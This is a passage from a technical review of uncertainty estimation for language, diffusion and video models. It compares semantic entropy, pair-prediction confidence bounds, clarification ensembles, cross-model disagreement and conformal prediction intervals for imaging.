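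Neither argument works when several answers are right. For the parts of the fire triangle, Tomov and colleagues estimate true shares of 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that matches these shares has an entropy of 1.1 nats and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that says "heat" 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time has an entropy of only 0.39 nats, so it would rank as more certain even though it fits the true shares worse, with a KL divergence of 0.89.

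To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true share of each answer to about 3,000 questions by counting how often the answer occurs with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. They measured how well semantic entropy ranked the questions by epistemic uncertainty, on a scale that works like AUROC. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where they assumed one right answer per question. On the two datasets whose questions have several answers, it scored 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67. For the most ambiguous questions, many scores tended to be lower when epistemic uncertainty was higher.

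But "heat" serves a user who asks for one component of the fire triangle equally well every time. The test counts any departure from the Wikipedia shares as uncertainty, even if every answer is correct. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these shares with unlimited data. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) finds that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder to learn, which is a further reason to doubt that models would do so.

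### Tests that count wrong answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, asked instead whether uncertainty scores predict wrong answers. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has one question with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that lacks necessary information ("When was that building constructed?"). The right response to the third kind is to ask for clarification.

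In tests on three instruct models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, all the uncertainty scores tracked answer quality best on questions with a single answer. When several answers were valid, scores based on token probabilities could do better than scores that compare samples, because different correct answers look like disagreement between samples.

When questions had missing information, the models usually chose one interpretation and answered without asking for clarification. If every run chooses the same interpretation, the samples agree despite the ambiguity, so an ambiguous question can also produce a consistent error. Asking the model to state its confidence worked well on these questions, especially for larger models. On a mixture of all three types, however, methods that compare samples often gave the best results.

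Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions. Giving the error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous improved the prediction–rejection ratio by more than 10 points for some scores. But sample spread identifies ambiguous questions poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.73 for the model's internal activity.

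An earlier finding by Yang and colleagues (2025) seems to conflict with these results: entropy and agreement between responses remained reliable on questions with several answers. But as Tomov and colleagues point out, models in that study had to list all the valid answers at once. The complete list is then the single right answer, so a model that knows it should give the same list every time. Asking for all the answers can remove some harmless variety when the list is short.

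### How common is each case?

No study described here counts all four cases for one model, but several give partial estimates. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Their results for an uninformative score imply that this share ranged from 14% to 44% across the two models and two question sets. Consistent errors are therefore common among small models on difficult factual questions.

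Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite estimates that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA and more than half of natural search queries are ambiguous. Harmless variety caused by ambiguity must be rarer than ambiguity itself, because models often settle on one interpretation. Creative requests and questions with several right answers also produce harmless variety, and how common they are depends on what people use the system for.

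Under the AUROC formula, semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.79 in the original experiments corresponds to $a + b = 42\%$, and its 0.58 on TruthfulQA corresponds to 84%. These percentages are approximate because real scores are graded and the samples were few.

All these estimates come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most from models with fewer than 30 billion. Larger models store more knowledge, which should reduce both consistent and varied errors, but it is not clear which kind would fall faster. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B had as much confidence in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more. Kim and colleagues expect that as models learn to express uncertainty more often, most of their remaining errors will be confident ones.

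## Separating lack of knowledge from ordinary variety

Semantic entropy was the same for the Dogri question, where the model was guessing, and the fire triangle question, where every answer was right. Sampling more answers in the same way would not separate the two cases. Comparing two coins shows why, and what extra information would help.

### Two coins

Suppose we have two coins, and we know that one is fair. The other lands heads with an unknown probability $p$, and every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The best prediction for a single flip is 50% heads for both coins, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from samples of a single flip.

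The coins differ once the predictor sees a real flip before predicting the next one. The first flip of the fair coin carries no information, so the second matches it half the time. For the unknown coin, a head is evidence that $p$ is high, and the chance of a match is

$$\int_0^1 \big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]\, dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

If heads count as 1, a single flip of either coin has variance 1/4. For the unknown coin, the law of total variance splits this into 1/6 from chance and 1/12 from not knowing $p$. The rise in the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3 gives the second part directly, since $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac1{12}$.

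### Training on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to generative models. Each training example has a question and two independent answers, for instance from two experts. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Johnson and colleagues compare the second step to cheating in an exam, where a student who knows the subject gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's answer.

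Let $p_1(y)$ be the model's probability for $y$ as the first answer, and $p_2(y \mid y)$ its probability for $y$ again after seeing $y$. Two scores follow:

$$V(y) = p_1(y)\,\big[p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\big], \qquad C(y) = \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y \mid y)}$$

For the fair coin $V$ is 0 and $C$ is 1. For the unknown coin they are 1/12 and 3/4.

If the model is calibrated on pairs, $V$ equals the average squared difference between its probability and the true one across the inputs it cannot tell apart. A small $V$ therefore means that the model's probability is close to the true one for most of those inputs. If $V$ is 0.0005, for example, at least 95% of them have a true probability within 10 percentage points of the model's.

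The confidence score $C$ is more useful for text, where even a correct sentence can have a low probability. Suppose a model knows a digit of π and has ten equally likely ways of stating it. Each wording has a probability of 0.1, and seeing one of them doesn't change these probabilities, so $C$ is 1. If the model instead has only one wording but is guessing among ten equally likely digits, each answer also has a probability of 0.1. But seeing one true answer would settle the digit, so $p_2$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.1.

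Johnson and colleagues prove that the chance of giving an answer that the experts would never give is at most $1 - C$. The reason is short. Let $P$ be the true probability of the answer $y$, which varies among the inputs that the model cannot tell apart. Its mean is $p_1$ and the mean of its square is $p_1 p_2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\Pr(P > 0) \;\ge\; \frac{p_1^2}{p_1\,p_2} = C$$

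These results require two independent answers from the same source and a model that is calibrated on pairs. The method for choosing the answer must also depend on the question only through the model's probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, the model can be miscalibrated if a separate set of paired answers is used to calculate how much to widen its intervals. The guarantees hold on average over questions, not for each one.

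They also describe the people who supplied the answers rather than the facts. If every expert believes a myth, the model can learn to repeat it with $C = 1$.

### How well pair prediction works

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had each sorted into ten categories. The model had to predict what share of people chose each category. In a harder version, the researchers added categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error.

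| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement among its members did not change. Networks that all fail to learn the same pattern can still agree, so disagreement can fail to reveal errors that the members share.

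In an experiment with text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer on pairs of true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number", with early digits appearing more often than later ones. They then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the bound $1 - C$, and filtering by $C$ worked at least as well as filtering by probability or by grouping answers by meaning. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" had a confidence of 0.53 and "Sure, that's six" had 0.25.

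$C$ sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it was about 10,000 for a few malformed sentences. Calibration over all possible pairs of sentences is hard to achieve, so Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting answers whose $C$ is far from 1 in either direction.

In a third test, a model imitated experts who crossed a frozen lake and always avoided an unsafe patch, but the model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, simple imitation would have meant crossing at random. The confidence score was low for routes across the lake, because a second expert's route would have helped reveal where the patch was. Filtering kept only the routes around the lake.

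### Putting the first answer in the prompt

Few datasets have two independent answers to each question. In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterated prompting, which works without new training. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as asking the same model repeatedly, adding its earlier answers to later prompts, and measuring inconsistencies in the resulting probabilities.

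Such inconsistencies can bound the model's error if real answers are independent once the question is fixed. Let $q(y_1, y_2)$ be the model's probability of answering $y_1$ and then, with $y_1$ in the prompt, $y_2$. The true probability of the pair is $p^*(y_1)\,p^*(y_2)$, and the divergence between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^* p^*) = I_q(Y_1; Y_2) + \mathrm{KL}(q_1 \| p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(q_2 \| p^*)$$

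Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the model's distributions for each answer on its own. The mutual information $I_q$ is how much the first answer reduces the entropy of the second. The other two terms cannot be negative, so $I_q$ is a lower bound on the model's error about pairs. $I_q$ is 0 for the fair coin and 0.08 bits for the unknown one.

This bound doesn't require calibration, but it has two weaknesses. A model that repeats a myth every time has a mutual information of 0, however wrong it is. Also, part of the error may come from how the model responds to the prompt. If a model correctly predicts 50% heads for the fair coin but copies any outcome given in its prompt, the mutual information is a full bit, all of it due to the copying. Similarly, a model whose prompt already lists "heat" as one part of the fire triangle may avoid repeating it. Training on real pairs discourages both copying and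 avoidance, because they raise the log loss.

Hamidieh and colleagues note that iterated prompting has improved on simple disagreement mainly for questions with several answers, and has had limited benefit on standard questions with one. This fits Tomov and colleagues' argument that high entropy is already a sign of missing knowledge when a question has one right answer.

### Splitting the spread by interpretation

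For ambiguous questions, another approach is to resolve the ambiguity and see how much disagreement remains. Hou and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as input clarification ensembling. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player.

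A language model first writes several clarified versions of the question. The model under test then answers each version several times. If $C$ now stands for the clarification, the total entropy of the answers has two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big] + I(Y; C \mid x)$$

The first term is the average entropy within a clarification, and the second is the variation between clarifications. Suppose the two clarifications are equally likely, and the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to one and "Yogi Berra" to the other. The total entropy is 1 bit, all of it between clarifications. If the model instead splits its answers about the player equally between Yogi Berra and Joe DiMaggio, the total rises to 1.5 bits. The additional 0.5 bits are within clarifications, so asking the user which meaning they intended would not remove them.

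Walha and colleagues' method, Spectral Uncertainty, replaces the clusters of equivalent answers with degrees of similarity. Like kernel language entropy, it computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. For two answers, the entropy is 1 bit if their similarity is 0, 0.81 bits if it is 0.5, and 0 if it is 1. This entropy can be split into the same two parts.

In the table, the AUROCs for ambiguity use only the variation between clarifications, while those for errors use the total.

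| Test and model | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguity in AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Errors on TriviaQA, Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Errors on TriviaQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance at finding ambiguous questions, as in the study by Staliūnaitė and colleagues. Clarifications helped, but the AUROC was still modest, at 0.60 to 0.69. On a set of artificial ambiguous instructions, Spectral Uncertainty reached 0.86 with both models.

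The newer methods' improvement in error detection may come partly from larger samples. They used ten answers for each of up to ten clarifications, or as many as 100 per question, while semantic entropy used only ten. Walha and colleagues also did not test the entropy within clarifications on its own, so the results don't establish how well it measures missing knowledge.

The split also depends on the model that writes the clarifications, which was GPT-4o in these tests. If the model omits the reading about players, any variation caused by that reading stays within the remaining clarifications and looks like missing knowledge.

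### Comparing different models

None of these ways of prompting a single model detects an error that the model makes every time, but another model might give a different answer. In April 2026, Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

They measure the similarity in meaning between answers on a scale where 1 means identical. If $S_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the whole group, the scores are

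$$\text{self-disagreement} = 1 - S_{\text{own}}, \qquad \text{cross-model term} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the group's, its self-disagreement is 0.05 and its cross-model term is 0.55, for a total of 0.60. Adding the two terms cancels $S_{\text{own}}$, so the total is the average difference between the model's answers and the group's.

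The most relevant test looked at the 5% of cases with the least self-disagreement across ten combined datasets. In this group, the cross-model term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. This difference shrank as self-disagreement rose. These results are evidence against an earlier rule of consulting a second model only when the first is moderately inconsistent, because that rule would skip the cases where a second model is most useful.

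The total also ranked errors better than self-disagreement when both used ten samples, two from each of five models for the total and all ten from one model for self-disagreement. The average AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. Among larger models answering SimpleQA's factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still close to chance.

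Comparing a model with others can also create false alarms. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model term worked best on datasets where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets). When models are good at different questions, a model that is right may disagree with others that are wrong. Summaries cause a similar problem because two good summaries of one article can differ in content.

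When Mistral 7B was the model under test, comparison with even a single smaller model improved the AUROC, but on TriviaQA larger and more capable models helped more. Part of the improvement therefore comes from knowledge that the comparison model has and Mistral lacks, which no analysis of Mistral's own samples could supply.

### Errors that models share

Cross-model comparison fails when the models give the same wrong answer. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data or design may agree too much, which makes the cross-model term too low. Some overlap is likely because developers train on much of the same public text, and some also train on the outputs of other models, as the developers of Olmo Think did.

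The results on TruthfulQA are consistent with the models sharing misconceptions. The gain in AUROC there was limited. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain fifth of the answers, 73% of the rest were correct if they ranked uncertainty by the total score, and 75% if they ranked it by self-disagreement alone. On HotpotQA the total score did better, at 69% against 66%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak result on TruthfulQA to questions with several valid answers. Shared errors would have the same effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Their measures of overlap between models count correct answers, so they don't show how often the models made identical mistakes.

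Shared errors limit how much comparing models helps, as the earlier formula for a score that records only agreement shows. Suppose 40% of a model's errors are consistent and 10% of its acceptable answers are varied, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. If other models repeat half of the consistent errors, comparing models reduces the 40% to 20%. But if they also disagree with more of the acceptable answers, raising the 10% to 25%, the AUROC rises only to 0.775.

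### One spread, two labels

Hamidieh and colleagues call the disagreement among one model's answers aleatoric, while Walha and colleagues call the disagreement that remains after a question is clarified epistemic. When a question is already clear, both labels can apply to the same disagreement.

| | What changes | Variation within each | Variation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidieh and colleagues | The model | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
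| Walha and colleagues | The interpretation of the question | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

The labels differ because the researchers hold different things fixed. When the model is fixed, the remaining variation is chance relative to that model, and doubt about whether it is the right model counts as epistemic. Walha and colleagues instead fix the interpretation, so they attribute the remaining variation to the model's limited knowledge and count doubt about what the user meant as aleatoric.

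Neither scheme's label for variation among a model's answers to one clear prompt is always right. Under the first scheme, the conflicting dates for Dogri would be aleatoric, although a better-trained model would not produce them. Under the second, answers that name different parts of the fire triangle would be epistemic, although every answer is correct and no further training is needed. In both schemes, this variation measures how inconsistently one model answers one prompt. To find out whether missing knowledge causes it, a tester also needs evidence such as pairs of real answers or a check against the truth.

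### Uncertainty about a diffusion model's weights

For image models, the most direct way to include doubt about the weights is to train several models and compare them.

Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, trained 30 small diffusion models from different random starting weights for each setting, using points in eight clusters around a circle as data. They measured precision, which is roughly the share of generated points that are realistic, and recall. The results varied more between models when there was less training data, as epistemic uncertainty should. The results also varied more for the shallowest and deepest networks than for those in between. These measurements describe how reliably training recovers the whole distribution, so they don't identify which samples are doubtful.

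Training 30 large image models would be far too expensive. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, Wan, Qu and Liu (2026) prefer dropout, which needs only one network. They also argue that uncertainty about the network affects the samples. If the network's errors act like random noise, these errors add to the noise that the sampler injects at every step, and the samples spread too widely. In a molecule, a small displacement of the atoms can make the structure chemically impossible. Some of the spread between samples may therefore come from an imperfect network, but we can't tell how much from the samples alone.

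A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty about the weights after a single training run. It treats them as following a bell curve centred on their trained values. The curvature of the training loss determines its width: if changing a weight barely affects the loss, the training data have left that weight uncertain. The covariance of the weights is approximately

$$\Sigma_\theta \approx (H + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

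where $H$ describes the curvature and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Even a network with 72,496 weights needs a matrix with about 5.3 billion entries. A common shortcut is to consider only the weights in the last layer.

BayesDiff (Kou and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut and tracks the variance of each pixel through the reverse diffusion process. According to *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026; not the team that proved the hardness theorem), BayesDiff's result combines uncertainty about the weights with random sampling noise. A high value may therefore mean only that the sampler added a lot of noise.

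Their own method, FLARE, was released in February 2026. It keeps the random noise fixed and estimates how much the finished sample would change if the weights were slightly different. At each reverse step it updates the covariance of the sample:

$$\Sigma_{t-1} = a_t^2\,\Sigma_t + b_t^2\, J_t\, \Sigma_\theta\, J_t^\top$$

Here $J_t$ describes how sensitive the predicted noise is to each weight, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants of the diffusion process. To reduce the computation, FLARE uses a random selection of weights from all layers. In one experiment it used 4,412 of the 72,496 weights, which reduced the matrix to about 19 million entries. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the network, the error from this selection shrinks as it includes more weights. The last-layer shortcut has no comparable guarantee.

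The methods were tested by discarding the most uncertain samples, usually half of the total, and training a classifier to distinguish the rest from real data. If filtering lowers the classifier's accuracy from 70% to 55%, it closes 75% of the gap to chance (50%). A negative figure means filtering made the generated samples easier to recognise.

| Artificial data | BayesDiff | Last-layer Laplace | FLARE |
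|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Waves of rising frequency | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Waves that die away | 10% | −19% | 85% |

FLARE did best on all three, although the paper's text gives 76% instead of 85% for the last one. On a grid of nine clusters, FLARE also assigned high uncertainty to samples between clusters, where BayesDiff often assigned low uncertainty.

These tests are small. The largest network had 72,496 weights, and none of the data were images. The formula also leaves out how changing an intermediate sample affects the network's later predictions, and this effect could raise or lower the estimated uncertainty.

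Realistic samples can still be wrong. A Laplace approximation measures how much uncertainty about the model's weights remains after training, not whether the training data apply to the new case. In the two-pixel example, a model trained on millions of correlated pairs would have little uncertainty about its weights but would still be overconfident where the pixels are unrelated.

### Vague prompts for video

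Video models usually work from text prompts, so the clarification approach applies to them too. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) use it in *How Confident are Video Models?*. In their method, S-QUBED, a language model rewrites the user's prompt as ten more specific ones, and the video model produces ten videos for each. "A cat doing something" allows more varied rewrites than "a cat napping", and S-QUBED measures this variety as aleatoric uncertainty. Like Walha and colleagues' method for text, it measures epistemic uncertainty as the average variety among outputs made from the same detailed prompt.

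To measure variety, Mei and colleagues convert each prompt or video into a point on a sphere, so that similar meanings lie close together. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to the points and compute its entropy. They then add the two entropies to obtain the total:

$$h(V \mid Z) + h(Z \mid \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the original prompt, $Z$ the detailed prompt and $V$ the video. Mei and colleagues present this sum as the entropy of the video, but it is actually the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt. Suppose ten equally likely rewrites all lead to the same video. The video has an entropy of 0, but the sum is 3.3 bits. The formula for clarification ensembles avoids this error because it counts differences between prompts only if they change the answer.

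The total can still be a useful score even if it isn't the entropy of the video. Mei and colleagues tested whether prompts with higher uncertainty led to less accurate videos, judged by how closely they matched the meaning of a real video of the same scene. On one dataset, the relationship was significant at the 99% level. On the other, it reached only 89.9%, below the usual 95% standard. They also tested the two parts separately on both datasets. Of those four results, only the one for epistemic uncertainty on the first dataset met the 95% standard, at 98.3%.

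All these results come from one model, Cosmos-Predict2. The method needs 100 videos for every prompt, and Mei and colleagues could not test Google's Veo 3 because they could generate at most 20 videos a month with it.

The opening example in the S-QUBED paper also shows a type of error that the method could miss. A model given a prompt for a video of Jeff Einstein walking on a beach generated one of Albert Einstein. If every video generated from a detailed prompt shows Albert, the videos vary little and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low, even though they show the wrong person.

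## What conformal prediction can repair

An engineer can adjust a model's stated ranges without knowing why its samples differ. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to measure how large the model's errors usually are for a given amount of spread, then widens the ranges to match. It guarantees that the ranges will contain the true answer at a chosen average rate, for any model and any distribution of data, as long as the known cases resemble the new ones.

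### A threshold from 99 known cases

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) traces to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It has five steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. Train the model on one part and keep the other, the calibration set, for setting a threshold.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is higher when the prediction fits the truth less well. The absolute error is a simple choice.
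3. Compute the score for each of the $n$ calibration cases.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new case, form the prediction set from every possible answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the rank is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose a model estimates the width of a spot on a scan, and the 90th smallest of its 99 errors is 1.4 mm. The prediction for a new scan is the model's estimate plus or minus 1.4 mm.

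The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, and it does not exceed the threshold in 90 of them. The rank test of Talts and colleagues uses the same argument but ranks the truth among samples for a single case. Conformal prediction ranks errors across cases, so it needs neither a correct prior nor an exact sampler.

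The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, when no scores are tied, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

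### From sample spread to intervals

An interval of plus or minus 1.4 mm has the same width for every scan. To make the width vary, an engineer can divide each error by the spread of the samples. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the samples for one case and $s$ their standard deviation, the score and the resulting interval are

$$\frac{|x - \bar{x}|}{s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{x} \pm \hat{q}\,s$$

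where $\hat{q}$ is the threshold. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), a study of measuring shapes with projected light, points out that $s$ can be any rough signal of uncertainty. Its scale needs no meaning of its own, because calibration learns the multiplier.

Conformal prediction can almost fully repair the intervals for the single pixel that DPS restored with too little spread, because the spread was too narrow by the same factor for every measurement. The 90% intervals contained the true value only about 76% of the time. The samples had a standard deviation of 0.22, and a large calibration set would raise its multiplier from 1.64 to about 2.33. The interval would then be $\pm 0.52$ with 90% coverage, compared with $\pm 0.50$ for the exact posterior.

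*pADAM* (2026) applied conformal calibration to a diffusion model of physical systems that received 30% of the spatial observations. With a target of 95%, calibration raised average coverage from 58.3% to 98.4% for predicting a later state, and from 36.3% to 99.8% for reconstructing an earlier one. The paper attributes the overshoot to small calibration sets.

Calibration can also shrink prediction sets that are too large. In *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, Ekmekci and Cetin (2025) combined samples from several trained copies of a generative model, so the spread included some uncertainty about the weights. They placed a narrow bell curve around each sample and included in the set every image whose combined density exceeded a threshold. In one test, DPS restored handwritten digits from 10% of their pixels. A threshold based on 100 training images made the sets larger than necessary,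 but one based on 100 separate calibration images brought average coverage close to every target they tried.

### Intervals for every pixel

A doctor cannot look through all plausible images, so much of the work on imaging gives an interval for each pixel instead. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) develops such intervals. A network predicts a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and calibration adjusts the limits. The paper tests the method on a form of light microscopy, fast MRI and electron microscopy of a fruit fly's brain.

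The calibration controls a risk, here the average share of pixels whose true value falls outside its interval. If $\ell$ is that share in one image, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{cal}}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell] \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, at least 90% of calibration sets give intervals that miss no more than 5% of pixels on average. Here $\delta$ limits the chance of drawing a calibration set whose intervals miss more than that, which the basic method does not do. To set the width, an engineer starts with very wide intervals and narrows them as long as an upper confidence limit on the risk (the average fraction of pixels missed) stays below $\epsilon$.

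*How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* (Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues, 2023) extends this to diffusion samples and distinguishes between covering the next sample and covering the truth. Given 128 samples, the range from the 6th smallest to the 123rd smallest value of a pixel contains the next sample's value with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds even if the sampler ignores the measurement, because it concerns only how samples compare with one another. Covering the true image requires calibration examples whose true images are known.

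The earlier procedure can widen every pixel's interval by the same amount. K-RCPS, the method of Teneggi and colleagues, sorts pixels into groups according to their errors on part of the calibration set and sets a separate amount for each group. In faces, the amounts followed features such as the eyes and lips, and in CT scans they followed the lungs and heart.

The table shows the average interval length on noisy images, as a fraction of the full brightness range. The limit on missed pixels was 10% for faces and 5% for CT scans, with 90% confidence.

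| Source of the intervals | Faces | CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted limits, as in Angelopoulos and colleagues | 0.484 | 0.294 |
| Dropout | 0.631 | 0.281 |
| Diffusion network retrained to predict limits, K-RCPS | 0.313 | 0.114 |
| 128 diffusion samples, same widening everywhere | 0.276 | 0.151 |
| 128 diffusion samples, K-RCPS | 0.264 | 0.137 |

All five kept the risk within the limit, but the longest intervals were more than twice as long as the shortest. Calibration makes the guarantee hold, but how informative the intervals are depends on the original signal. Repeated sampling was the better signal for faces, though not for CT scans.

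Limiting the average share of missed pixels may also be the wrong goal. If a lesion fills 1% of each scan, the intervals could miss every lesion pixel in every patient, and the average could still be below 5%.

### Bounds on the quality of a restoration

In *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025) similarly object that pixel-by-pixel maps do not measure uncertainty about larger structures such as tumours. Their method instead bounds how much a whole restoration differs from the unknown true image. One measure they use is DISTS, which compares structure and texture and gives lower scores to closer matches. Of the 35 measures in an earlier clinical MRI study, DISTS agreed best with radiologists' ratings.

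The method computes the DISTS value between the restoration and each of 32 approximate posterior samples, treating each sample as if it were the true image. The 95th percentile of these values is a first estimate of the upper bound. The method then uses the calibration set to choose a constant to add to this estimate, which corrects for the samples being few and inexact.

On noisy photographs of faces restored with DDRM, the bounds held for 95.0% of images, the intended rate. In the tests by Thong and colleagues, DDRM's regions almost never contained the true image, although Wen and colleagues changed its settings to make its samples more varied. A single bound for all images, computed without any samples, also held 95.0% of the time. The sample-based bound had the advantage of following the actual quality of each restoration.

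Wen and colleagues used this to shorten simulated MRI scans of knees. The scanner records a sixteenth of the data, then adds more in rounds until the DISTS bound falls below 0.16. Every scan needed half of the full data with the single bound, but more than 80% stopped at a quarter or less with the sample-based bound.

Stopping in this way weakens the guarantee. The bound held for 95.1% of all scans at each recording speed, but for only 93.2% of the restorations when scanning stopped. Some bounds fall below 0.16 because the restoration is good, and others because the bound is too low, so choosing scans with low bounds also selects some whose bounds are wrong. When the stopping rule used PSNR, the usual decibel measure, coverage remained 95.1%.

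### Several targets at once

One scan may be used to estimate several quantities. If five intervals each have 90% coverage and their errors are independent, all five are right only $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time. Raising each interval's coverage to 97.9% would bring the joint coverage back to 90%, but errors on the same scan tend to occur together, so this correction makes the intervals wider than necessary.

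*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) tested this on five knee conditions in fast MRI scans. The intervals that assumed independence had 93.4% joint coverage, against a target of 90%.

One can instead calibrate the largest of the five scores, so that one threshold covers all the targets. Scores on a larger scale then largely determine the threshold, which makes the other intervals too wide. The minimax method uses a separate set of cases to balance the scores. It is designed to keep the highest coverage of any single target as low as the joint guarantee allows. Its joint coverage on the knee conditions was 90.0%.

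Joint coverage can also fix the problem with scans that stop early. If the intervals from all rounds all contain the target at once 95% of the time, the interval from the final round contains it at least that often, whatever the stopping rule.

The target in the knee experiment was the output a classifier would give for the full scan, so the guarantee covers errors caused by recording less data, but not the classifier's mistakes about which patients have a torn meniscus.

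### What average coverage leaves out

Conformal prediction's basic guarantee is for marginal coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth, averaged over all cases. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and their intervals always contain the truth, while the other 20% are hard and their intervals contain it half the time. Marginal coverage is then $0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 90\%$. This meets a 90% guarantee, but a patient with a hard case still has a 50% chance of getting an interval that misses the truth.

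The two-pixel example shows why rescaling cannot correct this. Calibration with a single multiplier would widen the model's intervals from $\pm 0.72$ to $\pm 2.21$ and raise their average coverage from 41% to 90%. But the intervals would still be centred on 0.9 times the left pixel, although the two pixels are unrelated. Their coverage would be 97% when the left pixel is 0 and 66% when it is 2. An interval of $\pm 1.64$ around zero would be narrower and have 90% coverage in both cases.

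Scaling every interval by the same multiplier also preserves the order of their widths, so if a sampler spreads its samples more on easy cases than on hard ones, the calibrated intervals will still be wider on the easy cases. If all the samples for a case agree exactly, the spread is zero and no multiplier can widen the interval. Adding a fixed amount to every interval, as K-RCPS does within each group, widens even these intervals.

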